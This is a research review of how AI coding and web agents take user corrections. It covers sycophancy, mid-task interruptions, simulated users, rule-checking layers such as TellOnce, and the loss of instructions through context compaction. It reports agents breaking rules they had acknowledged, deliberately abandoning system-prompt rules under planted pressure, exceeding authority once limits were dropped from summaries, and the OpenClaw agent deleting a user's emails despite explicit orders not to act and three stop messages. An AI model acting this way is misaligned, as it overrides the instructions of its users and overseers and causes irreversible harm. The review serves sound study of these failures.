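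*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests real corrections in half of its questions, where the user asserts the right answer after the model gets it wrong. Models that accepted more of these corrections also accepted more false ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. Simple methods for making models cave less also made them less willing to accept useful corrections.

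The link between resisting false corrections and resisting true ones is partly unavoidable, because a model that can't check a bare assertion has little basis for judging whether it is true. The link also seems to come partly from shared mechanisms inside the model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that yielding to unsupported pressure and updating on real evidence rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Methods that reduced one often reduced the other, even when the researchers optimised for both resisting pressure and updating on evidence.

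Two GPT-5.6 models often followed a user's wrong guess in the search experiment, so caving is not limited to small open models. Training such models only to accept more corrections could easily make them cave more often.

### From a single question to a long task

In these tests, the model answers again immediately after the correction, so they measure only whether it acts on the correction once. An agent that fixed its design and then returned to the old one fifty steps later would still receive a full score.

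Changing an answer from B to C also requires no other changes. A coding agent told that its database design is wrong has to work out which of its later decisions depended on the mistake, and it could accept the correction completely and still miss one. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model is reluctant to discard finished work, because there is none to discard.

Tools could make agents better at using feedback than these results suggest. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* had to rely on their own reasoning, which had already failed. An agent with the rectangle problem could write a short program that generates a million random points and counts how many are closest to the centre. The program would return about one half, so the agent would no longer have to decide whether to trust its own geometric reasoning or someone else's.

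The effect of an agent's own history is harder to predict. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma a single one-letter answer with no reasoning. A long trajectory contains hundreds of the agent's own decisions, many made on the assumption that earlier ones were right. That history might strengthen the choice-supportive bias, or one visible answer might already produce most of it.

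## Corrections given in the middle of a long task

In several benchmarks published since April 2026, a user steps in partway through a longer task on websites or in software projects. Agents fail many of the tasks, but it is often hard to tell how many of those failures are related to the user's message.

### Interrupting a web task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on test websites including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. Claude Opus 4.5 split each request into an opening message and a later one in three ways. In an addition, the opening message leaves out a detail that the user supplies later. In a revision, it contains a wrong detail that the user later corrects. In a retraction, it contains an extra condition that the user later drops. The user's final request always matches the original task, so the original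 automatic check still works.

The researchers first let the agent work on the opening message until it finishes, and count its actions. They then replay the first 60% of those actions, insert the second message and let the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrives after the 12th. Runs differ in length, so interrupting all of them after the 12th action would reach some agents near the start of their work and others after they had finished.

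The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions of the message:

SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions of the message ÷ all tasks

When the correction added a detail, Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within ten actions and levelled off near 55%. Sonnet 4.5 went from roughly 40% to 44% over the same stretch, and Mistral Large 3 ended at 23%. Agents that used the new detail therefore mostly did so quickly.

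For comparison, the researchers ran each agent without the second message and still judged it by the user's final request. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5, calculated from the paper's counts of paired runs.

| Type of message | Completed without the message | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

Revisions provide the clearest evidence that agents can act on corrections. Opus 4.5 almost never got the right result when it saw only the original, wrong request, so it must have used the correction in nearly all the revision tasks it completed. Retractions are harder to interpret. The design required every message to change the right answer, yet Opus 4.5 completed 50 of the 165 tasks without being told that the user had dropped a condition. Either the condition often made no difference, or the agent had not followed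 it from the start.

Zou and colleagues don't report how often the agents succeed when given the full request from the start, so the remaining 45% of additions can't be read as ignored corrections. The interruption lowers Opus 4.5's success rate by about 5 points if it would complete 60% of the tasks with the full request, and by 35 points if it would complete 90%.

Many of the agents that failed after receiving the message probably tried to respond to it, because they wrote more than they did without it. An agent that ignored the message would have had little reason to write more. Opus 4.5 failed 73 of the addition tasks both with and without the message. On those tasks, it wrote 351 more tokens (words or parts of words) when it received the message, compared with about 1,600 tokens in an average uninterrupted run. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 2,624 more tokens with the message than without it.

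In one of the paper's examples, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported the times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site recalculate the route.

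More changes seem to make success less likely. When the user needed three messages to reach the final request, Opus 4.5 completed 42% of the tasks, compared with 52% to 55% when one message was enough. The opening requests also differed, so the comparison is rough. The paper also concludes that smaller models do worse after late interruptions, but its figures for this are unreliable. Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical results on all five websites at three of the four interruption points, which suggests that someone copied one model's results into the other's rows.

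None of these messages corrects a mistake the agent made. Even in a revision, the user made the error, and the agent had acted sensibly on what it knew. InterruptBench therefore tests whether an agent can change direction, but not whether it will accept criticism of its own work.

### Developers who reveal their requirements slowly

Coding benchmarks usually get their mid-task messages from a simulated user, a language model that plays the developer. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated user the full task specification and instructions to act like a busy senior developer. They based the instructions on thousands of real messages from the SWE-chat logs.

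The simulated developer opens with a short, vague request and approves any reasonable plan. Once the agent has written some code, the developer inspects it with search commands and raises one problem at a time. In one task, the developer asked for a way to carry several data streams over a single connection. In later messages, the developer asked for a different set of configuration fields, six exact counters and a different method for opening a stream. The original task's tests then scored the final code.

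The benchmark has 75 tasks, and the researchers also ran every agent on the original version, which gives the full request at the start. Averaged over two simulated developers, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, and GPT 5.5's from 48.0% to 24.7%. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the corrections explain only a small part of this loss. In it, the researchers replaced the demanding developer with a plainer simulated user who gives the requirements when the agent asks.

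| Agent | Full request at the start | Plainer user | Demanding developer (played by Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

Opus 4.8 lost 28 points in total, but it lost 21 points even with the plainer user, so something other than a long series of corrections must account for most of the loss. The simulated user may lose details when it rephrases the specification, and the tests often depend on details such as the exact name of a function or the order of its arguments. The differences between the last two columns are also small, given that each task is worth 1.3 points.

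The researchers had GPT 5.5 read 287 failed runs and give each run one or more labels. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%, and requirements the simulated developer had never mentioned made up 12%. Most of the rest were regressions, in which a later change broke something that had worked.

No label specifically covers a correction that the agent refused. The label for a forgotten requirement comes closest, since it includes any earlier request that the agent "ignored" and never implemented. An agent that dismissed a request would therefore get the same label as one that lost track of it.

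The paper's example of forgetting is fairly subtle. A developer working on a messaging library asked for a program to be notified when it stopped being the active reader of a queue, and later asked for a way to choose the active reader by hand. The agent built this feature, but the reader that was replaced got no notice. The agent had to see that the earlier request also applied to the new feature, which is harder than remembering the request.

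In the example of a regression, the developer explained what a program should do when it had to merge two lists without a key to match their items. The agent revised the code to handle this case, but several revisions later the final code no longer handled it.

The agents put most of what the developer wanted into the code in some form. Sonnet 4.6 graded each revision against a checklist of the task's goals. By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 itself had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. The success rate can still be low because a single missing requirement fails the whole task.

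Kimi K2.6 had a different problem in that it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer had mentioned the remaining requirements. Its low score is partly a result of stopping too soon, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would have handled the corrections it never received.

### Counting how often an agent needs correcting

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) modeled their simulated users more closely on real people. They rebuilt 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions as tasks, each with a simulated user based on what that session's developer wanted and when they stepped in.

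After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user reads a summary of the work. It stays silent by default, but it can send a message that asks a question, redirects the agent, adds a requirement or points to something outside the project. For example, if the original developer complained that the agent edited the wrong file, the simulated user should complain only when the new agent makes a similar mistake.

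The benchmark measures how much correction each agent needs, counting an explicit correction as 1 and a hint that something may be wrong as 0.2. Opus 4.8 completed 63% of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax M2.7 completed 40% and needed 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between success rate and the amount of correction needed was −0.92.

This strong relationship is little evidence of how well agents update, because better agents make fewer mistakes in the first place. An agent gets a count of 2 if it makes two different mistakes and fixes each after one correction, or if it makes one mistake and has to be corrected twice. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to record whether each correction repeats an earlier one. The main results also don't include a single-request version of the tasks or a breakdown of why runs failed, so they don't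 show how many runs failed because the agent mishandled corrections.

### When the user edits the code

In SWE-Touch, the user intervenes by editing the agent's code. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) designed these "Counter-Edits" to be plausible but wrong (*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*).

To make an edit, the researchers find the part of the program that matters for the task and have a separate agent write a small change there. For ordinary bug fixes, the edit averages seven lines. They check that the edit doesn't solve the task and, in most cases, that a known correct fix fails while the edit is in place. The agent therefore usually can't succeed by adding the right fix and leaving the user's code alone.

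The software inserts the edit when the agent reaches the relevant code, and tries to insert it again up to two more times. With each attempt, GPT-4o, simulating a user, sends a message insisting that the edit is correct. By the third message, the simulated user tells the agent to stop reverting it.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with these interventions. SWE-bench Verified consists of relatively small bug fixes in Python projects. SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE have longer tasks, in which the edits came a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through.

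| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 → 83.3 | 68.0 → 68.0 | 56.0 → 46.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 → 79.2 | 38.0 → 38.0 | 64.0 → 56.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 → 62.7 | 30.6 → 24.6 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 → 66.2 | 32.6 → 24.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 → 70.3 | 36.0 → 26.0 | 4.1 → 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 → 63.8 | 34.0 → 32.0 | 4.1 → 2.0 |
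| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 → 68.3 | 43.1 → 32.8 | 19.4 → 16.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 → 64.3 | 50.0 → 48.0 | 18.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 → 40.7 | 20.0 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Opus 4.8 lost 10.0 points on DeepSWE, but only 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified and none on SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE had 25 tasks, each run twice, so the loss amounts to five runs out of 50. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 also lost about twice as much on DeepSWE after one edit as after three. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated edits help strong models find the conflict, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance. The models that lost nothing on DeepSWE had scores near zero to begin with.

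The researchers also tested the edit and the message separately, using four models on the easier tasks. The message alone changed the success rate by between −2.0 and +3.0 points, while the edit alone lowered it for all four models, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. In another control, seven models received a small edit that was a step towards the solution. Their average success rate fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points when the same models received Counter-Edits. The harm therefore came mainly from wrong code in the project, not from the interruption or the user's insistence.

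The right response to a Counter-Edit is to overrule the user, so SWE-Touch tests the opposite of accepting a correction. Models that more often rewrote or removed the edit in their failed runs also tended to have smaller losses overall. An agent that rejected every suggestion would do well on SWE-Touch and badly on SWE-INTERACT, where the developer is right. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had the highest average scores on SWE-INTERACT and the smallest losses on SWE-bench Verified, so they probably don't simply accept or reject whatever the user suggests. They also program better than most of the other models, which helps on both benchmarks.

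One failed run by Opus 4.8 shows that the way a message is delivered can affect the result. The agent mistook the user's message for "injected text" in a command's output and concluded that it was a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent). It ignored the message and wrote the right fix, but it never removed the user's edit, so the final file contained the correct code followed by three copies of the wrong code. An agent that makes this mistake might also ignore a correct warning, and the failure would then be partly due to how the harness delivered the message.

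### Results for the newest models

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested eleven agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks. The simulated user could describe a problem clearly or vaguely, and could have a correct theory about the cause, a mistaken one or none. These traits changed from turn to turn, at rates the researchers had measured in thousands of real development sessions. The researchers drew the sequence of traits for each task in advance, so every agent faced the same one.

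The software runs the tests after every turn, so the results show how much an agent improves during the conversation. The last column below is calculated from the published success rates.

| Agent | Solved after 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 8 turns | First-turn failures solved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 74% |
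| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 58.3% | 80.6% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% | 47% |

Scores after one turn are low partly because, in 22 of the tasks, the user reveals a second issue only after the agent has fixed the first. Fable 5.1 also refused some tasks, which count as failures. The final scores of the top three agents differ by a single task.

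The leading agents eventually solved most of the tasks they had not solved in the first turn, but it is less clear how much of this progress counts as updating on corrections. In one session, the user wanted a date that could be saved as text, and the agent added an option for this. The user then said the format had to be selectable, and the agent made it selectable. Finally, the user said calls using an argument named "pattern" still failed, and the agent added that argument. The agent did what the user asked each time, and its first two versions failed because it did not yet have all the information it needed.

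An extra turn also gives an agent another chance to find its own mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models could fix many errors without any feedback, and UserSWE has no comparison in which the user only says "try again".

The researchers compared their changeable user with an ideal user, who was always clear and correct, on the 50 tasks with a single issue. They scored each task from 1 for a solution in the first turn down to 0.2 for one in the fifth, and 0 for no solution. GPT-6-Astra's average fell from 0.656 with the ideal user to 0.580 with the changeable one. Opus 5's fell only from 0.688 to 0.668, and Kimi-K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. The choice of user can therefore change the gap between two agents' scores.

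Some users in UserSWE start with a wrong theory and give it up only when the agent produces evidence, such as a test result. This is the benchmark's most relevant feature for updating. But these users are rare, because UserSWE copies the rates found in real sessions, and only 2.8% of those opened with a mistaken theory. The paper reports no separate results for them.

### How far to trust a simulated user

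A simulated user lets researchers run many agents on the same task, but the model playing the user can affect the score. On SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did. GPT 5.5 inspected the code more thoroughly, running about 90 commands per task compared with Opus 4.7's 19, and spread its requests over more messages. The eight-point gap is larger than the effect of making the simulated user more demanding.

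A simulated user can also leave out something the agent needs, and the agent isn't at fault for failing to follow a correction it never received. Such omissions accounted for 12% of the failure labels on SWE-INTERACT. On SWE-Together, the simulated users scored between 0.71 and 0.74 out of 1 for how completely they conveyed the original developers' requests.

Checking the simulated user's messages can catch some of these problems. On UserSWE, one model judges the agent's work and writes the user's next message, and a model from another company reviews both before they take effect. The reviewer rewrote 40.9% of the first model's decisions. People also reviewed each task's simulated messages at least once and changed the underlying rules when a message was implausible.

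SWE-Together asked four people to pick out the real user from pairs of conversations. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This shows that the simulated conversations look natural, but not that the real developer would have sent the same correction at that moment or carried on after the third mistake.

The simulated developer in SWE-INTERACT also knows the full specification from the beginning, whereas a real developer may only discover what they want by looking at the agent's work. Real users can interrupt an agent as soon as they see it going wrong, but the simulated users in SWE-Together have to wait until it finishes its turn, by which time it may have built much more on top of the mistake.

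### What each benchmark can say about updating

The benchmarks differ mainly in what they compare an interrupted run with, and this determines what a failure means.

| Benchmark | Comparison | What it can show about updating |
|---|---|---|
| InterruptBench | The same task without the user's second message | Whether agents use a change in the request, but not how much the interruption costs |
| SWE-INTERACT | The full request from the start | How much success agents lose when requirements arrive gradually, but not how much of the loss comes from unheeded corrections |
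| SWE-Together | Other agents with the same simulated user | How often agents need correcting, but not how often they ignore a correction |
| SWE-Touch | No edit, a message alone or a helpful edit | Whether agents overrule a user who is wrong |
| UserSWE | A user who is always clear and correct | How quickly agents reach a solution in conversation, but not what they would have fixed without feedback |

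None of these five benchmarks isolates the case in which a user correctly warns that the agent's whole plan is failing. The simulated user in SWE-Together can redirect an agent that has gone off track. Some of those messages may be such warnings, but the main results don't separate them from complaints about details. In the other four, the user changes the request, points out particular problems or makes a bad edit.

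A small pilot in *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) included a simulated user, the Mind Changer, who rejects the agent's approach partway through a task and demands another. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, solved 4 of 11 tasks with this user and 3 of 11 with the original single request. The samples are too small to show whether the Mind Changer made a difference.

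In the paper's detailed example, the agent had to fix a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. Its first change was apparently the same short fix that had solved the task under the original request. The Mind Changer replied that the change was "missing the point" and told the agent to "completely pivot" to another method. The agent switched in its next turn without objecting, and its code passed the tests after three more rounds of corrections.

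The agent was willing to abandon its plan, but the plan had probably been right. The user offered no evidence that the plan would fail, and the agent had very little finished work to give up.

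## Corrections that agents acknowledge and then break

An agent can restate a correction accurately and still break it, because the restatement and the agent's later actions are separate outputs. By the time the agent acts, its context may hold thousands of lines of code and test results, with the acknowledgement only a small part of the text. Unless the harness checks the agent's work against its promise, nothing stops the agent from breaking it.

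Whether an agent follows a correction also depends on when the correction applies. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user complains that the agent left debug files behind again and tells it to clean them up before stopping. The agent can agree immediately, but it has to remember the rule at the end of a task, when the work already looks finished.

### Having a rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues took their cases from one person's work with coding agents over about two months. The 32 transcripts were roughly a million tokens each and contained 142 cases in which an agent violated a correction. The researchers turned 19 of these cases into new tasks with 29 checks, and used the other 123 to give agents the user's preferences in different forms.

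| What the agent received | Checks satisfied, average of six models |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit checks | 70.1% |

Some of the failures with Mem0 may have occurred because it retrieved the wrong memories, but agents that were given all the rules also failed. Leaving out the irrelevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list probably wasn't the cause. In some runs, agents recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

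The researchers kept only preferences that had repeatedly caused trouble for this user. Agents would probably do better on a random sample of corrections.

### How TellOnce enforces a correction

TellOnce is a software layer added to an existing agent without changing the model. It uses a language model to check each user message for lasting requirements. It stores "in this project, do not add new dependencies" as a rule for that project, but not "For this refactor only, add no dependencies", which is temporary. Each rule includes its conditions and exceptions, and a later message can revise it.

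TellOnce then tries to build a check for the rule. A simple program can enforce a word limit, but a rule about preserving comments that explain a workaround needs a language model to compare the old and new files. Before using a check, TellOnce generates three to nine examples of work that follows the rule, breaks it or falls outside it. A separate model call labels them without seeing the intended answers. If the labels disagree, TellOnce revises the check, up to three times. If a clear rule still has no working check, TellOnce gives it to the agent only as advice.

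In later tasks, checks can run before the agent acts, after it produces a file, and before it replies. The software can block an action or prompt the agent to revise its work.

To test this, the researchers had simulated users with three sets of preferences correct agents on a series of training tasks. They then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without corrections. The study used tasks from two benchmarks, ClawArena and MemoryArena. Information changes during the ClawArena tasks, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning travel. The table shows the percentage of responses that broke at least one preference.

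| Benchmark | Model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

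The best competing memory system, PGMem, had violation rates of 73.6% to 88.1% on ClawArena. TellOnce's task scores were within about 1.6 points of the best alternative's, so the agents did not neglect the task to follow the preferences.

In most of these comparisons, giving the agents the rules accounted for most of the improvement. Checking then lowered violations by another 15 to 16 points on ClawArena and by 1 to 3 points on MemoryArena. The model and the stored rules were the same with and without the checks, so the agent must have been able to comply in the cases that succeeded only with checks. Because it did comply when the software intervened, stubborn disagreement is an unlikely cause of the violations. More likely, the agent overlooked the rule when it acted or gave priority to the task.

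The experiment can't show whether agents lose track of the rule or fail to notice when they break it, because a check tells the agent whether it has broken the rule and also reminds it of the rule at the right time. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the rule's text at the same points without saying whether the agent had broken it. If the reminder worked as well as the check, the agents' main problem would be keeping the rule in mind. If it didn't, they probably needed help noticing their own violations.

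The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Luna's violation rate when the rules were given as text had a standard deviation of 16 points across the three simulated users, and the researchers did not match computation between methods. Even with the full system, Haiku 4.5 broke a preference in more than two-thirds of its ClawArena responses, so checking is far from a complete remedy.

### Saying that no edit is needed

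Two preprints from October 2026 compare agents' actions with their own words. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask agents ten times in a row to refactor the same program, or improve its code without changing what it does. The developer never said what to change or why. The 60 programs were already fairly clean, and most of the measured improvement in quality came in the first turn. Across five models and 3,000 turns, agents left the code unchanged only 454 times.

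Agents sometimes edited the code in the same turn in which they apparently said it needed no more changes. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 71.7% of such turns on student projects and 24.3% on short algorithms. GPT-5.5 did so in 4.0% of such turns on the algorithms.

These rates are less reliable than they look. A keyword detector identified the statements, and it was judged correct when a turn it flagged contained no edits. Its precision was 0.72, which implies that about 167 of roughly 597 flagged turns did contain edits. The test counts those turns as detector errors, but the main analysis counts them as contradictions by the agent. An agent that tidied one method and then wrote that the code was now in good shape might trigger the detector without contradicting anything. Someone would have to read the 167 replies to find out how many were real contradictions.

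Agents' behavior after they first stopped editing is better evidence, because measuring it requires no keywords. On the algorithms, Opus 4.8 first left the code alone after about three turns, earlier than any other model. It resumed editing when the requests continued, and its later edits totaled 6.69 times the size of the original program. The user was asking for those edits, so this is closer to giving in to the user than to ignoring a correction, but it shows that an agent's decision to stop may not last beyond the next message.

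### Reporting a conflict and following the old file

Coding agents read a project's instruction file at the start of each session. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which this file was out of date. For example, the file might specify "print" for messages while all the existing code used a logging tool. Agents then had to add a feature that required four or five choices between the old convention and the current one.

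Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the outdated file. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. It also changed existing code to fit the outdated file in 20 runs, and 17 of those runs ended with failures in the tests that came with the project.

Claude Code's words did not really contradict its actions. In one reply, it wrote that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", the instruction file, so it had taken the code to be wrong. The researchers knew that the file was outdated, but the agent could not easily tell whether that was the case or the team had adopted a new convention and not yet converted its code. With no user to answer questions, it was reasonable to follow the written instruction and report the mismatch.

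Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the harness, which gives the model the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output, partly so that text planted in a web page or file can't take control of an agent.

When the researchers added a sentence that told agents to follow the existing code in such conflicts to the user's own instruction file, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. This fits their explanation, but an explicit order to prefer the code might work even if that explanation is wrong. A better test would put the same sentence in an ordinary project document that the agent opens with a tool. If the source's rank explains the result, the sentence should have much less effect there.

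The explanation also suggests a risk for users who correct an agent by editing its code. The agent would receive the edit as tool output and might undo it to follow an old line in the instruction file.

### How compaction removes a correction

In the experiments described so far, the agents could still read the rule they broke, but compaction may remove the rule altogether. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted standing instructions, such as a request to see emails before the agent sends them, into histories of about 100,000 tokens. They then shortened the histories with several methods, most of which had a language model write a summary. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived.

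The models kept instructions near the end more often. In one test on agent trajectories, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b kept 80% of the instructions in the latest user message, 57% of those in the middle and 36% of those in the first message. Most of the models were fairly small. GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, kept up to 98% of the instructions in one setting but 6.7% in another.

More capable models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first context summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although both were prompted to preserve constraints.

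The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions from Baumann and colleagues' logs. The summaries kept 81% of users' constraints overall. They omitted 6.2% of feature requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from its files, but an order to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. Many corrections are orders of this kind, including the developer's demand that the agent stop changing the Cognito user pool.

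Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether losing a rule makes agents break it. None of the seven models broke rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, while those rules were still in context. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%. To rule out context length as the cause, Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, a long history that included the rule, and it never broke the rule. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that agents exceeded their authority in 87% of cases when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them.

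These experiments provide strong evidence that a lost rule can cause violations. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Chen deliberately used very short summaries. When the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, violations fell from 28% to 7%. In real sessions, Tang and colleagues traced only a small share of breakdowns to context loss of any kind.

### Summer Yue's inbox

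The best-known case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to," according to her posts (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out old messages. In about two minutes she sent it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

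According to Yue, the first failure happened because her large inbox triggered compaction and the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, since the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. But her posts don't include the compaction summary, which would show whether the instruction had survived. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also presents this as Yue's explanation, not as an established cause.

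Wang and colleagues built a similar task with 460 emails and gpt-oss-120b. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards agents deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. They did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived. These rates are rough because the 100 sessions continued from only 20 different summaries. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is possible but does not confirm it.

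Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so restoring a lost rule helps, but the agent can still break it. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

The harness is probably part of the reason Yue's stop messages had no effect. A lost instruction can't explain it, because she sent them while the agent was already deleting emails. OpenClaw recognises certain messages as commands to end a run, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model's judgment. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was one of them. In release notes published soon after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) listed "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among its newly added stop phrases. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks,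 and stopping a run* now also lists "stop don't do anything". OpenClaw therefore probably didn't recognise Yue's messages as stop commands when she sent them.

Yue's posts and the screenshot don't show whether the model received the messages during the run. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can pass an ordinary message to an agent during a run or hold it until the run ends. If it held Yue's messages, the model had no chance to act on them. If it passed them on, the model continued after receiving three clear orders to stop, which would be a much more serious failure.

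The agent later admitted breaking Yue's rule and saved a new "hard rule" in its memory, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It could have based the admission on Yue's complaints, so the admission doesn't show that the agent had the original rule in context when it deleted the emails.

### Rules that give way under pressure

Some agents follow a rule at first and abandon it later, even though it stays in their context. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent received one rule in its system prompt, followed by 12 coding requests. In one version, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. The code contained planted comments opposing the rule, ranging in tone from a colleague's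 tip to a warning about legal trouble.

GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth request. A second model that reviewed the logs classified these violations as deliberate. The other two models mostly followed the rule.

How often the models broke a rule depended heavily on the direction of the pressure. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often abandoned a rule to pass on raw user data in response to comments in favor of privacy. They rarely broke the opposite rule, which protected privacy, in response to comments claiming that raw data was more useful. Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy more readily. Saebo and colleagues conclude that models more readily break rules that conflict with values they hold strongly.

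It is less clear whether the agents broke the rules more often simply because time had passed. They read more hostile comments as they worked, so the accumulating arguments in those comments may explain the increase. In one version without such comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also broke the rule more often over time. A separate model found no sign that either agent had planned to break it, so these violations could be lapses or coding mistakes.

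The results also limit Xu and Wu's explanation for outdated files. In both experiments, the rule was in an instruction file and the opposing evidence was in the code. Xu and Wu's agents usually followed the file, but GPT-5 mini came to follow the comments, so an instruction's rank can't be the only thing that matters. The experiments also differ in that skipping a security check involves a model's values, while choosing between "print" and logging has little to do with them. A user's correction may likewise be harder for a model to keep following if it asks for something the model has learned to avoid, although ordinary projects rarely contain a series of comments written to argue against it.

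## Carrying on after the evidence says stop

Agents also persist with unworkable plans when no user has objected and the only signs of trouble are error messages and other tool results, so reluctance to accept a person's criticism can't be the only reason they fail to change course. The dead-end searches described earlier made most agents only slightly less likely to look elsewhere, but those agents could still find the answer by themselves. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on tasks that the agents often couldn't finish without outside help.

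### Twelve faults in the environment

Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, starts with 102 ordinary bug-fixing tasks from ten Python projects. The researchers left the bugs fixable but put faults into the agent's environment. They used twelve faults of four types.

| Type of fault | Number | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | 6 | The source code is read-only | Check for a permitted way round, then report that it needs help |
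| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Finish the repair and say that it is untested |
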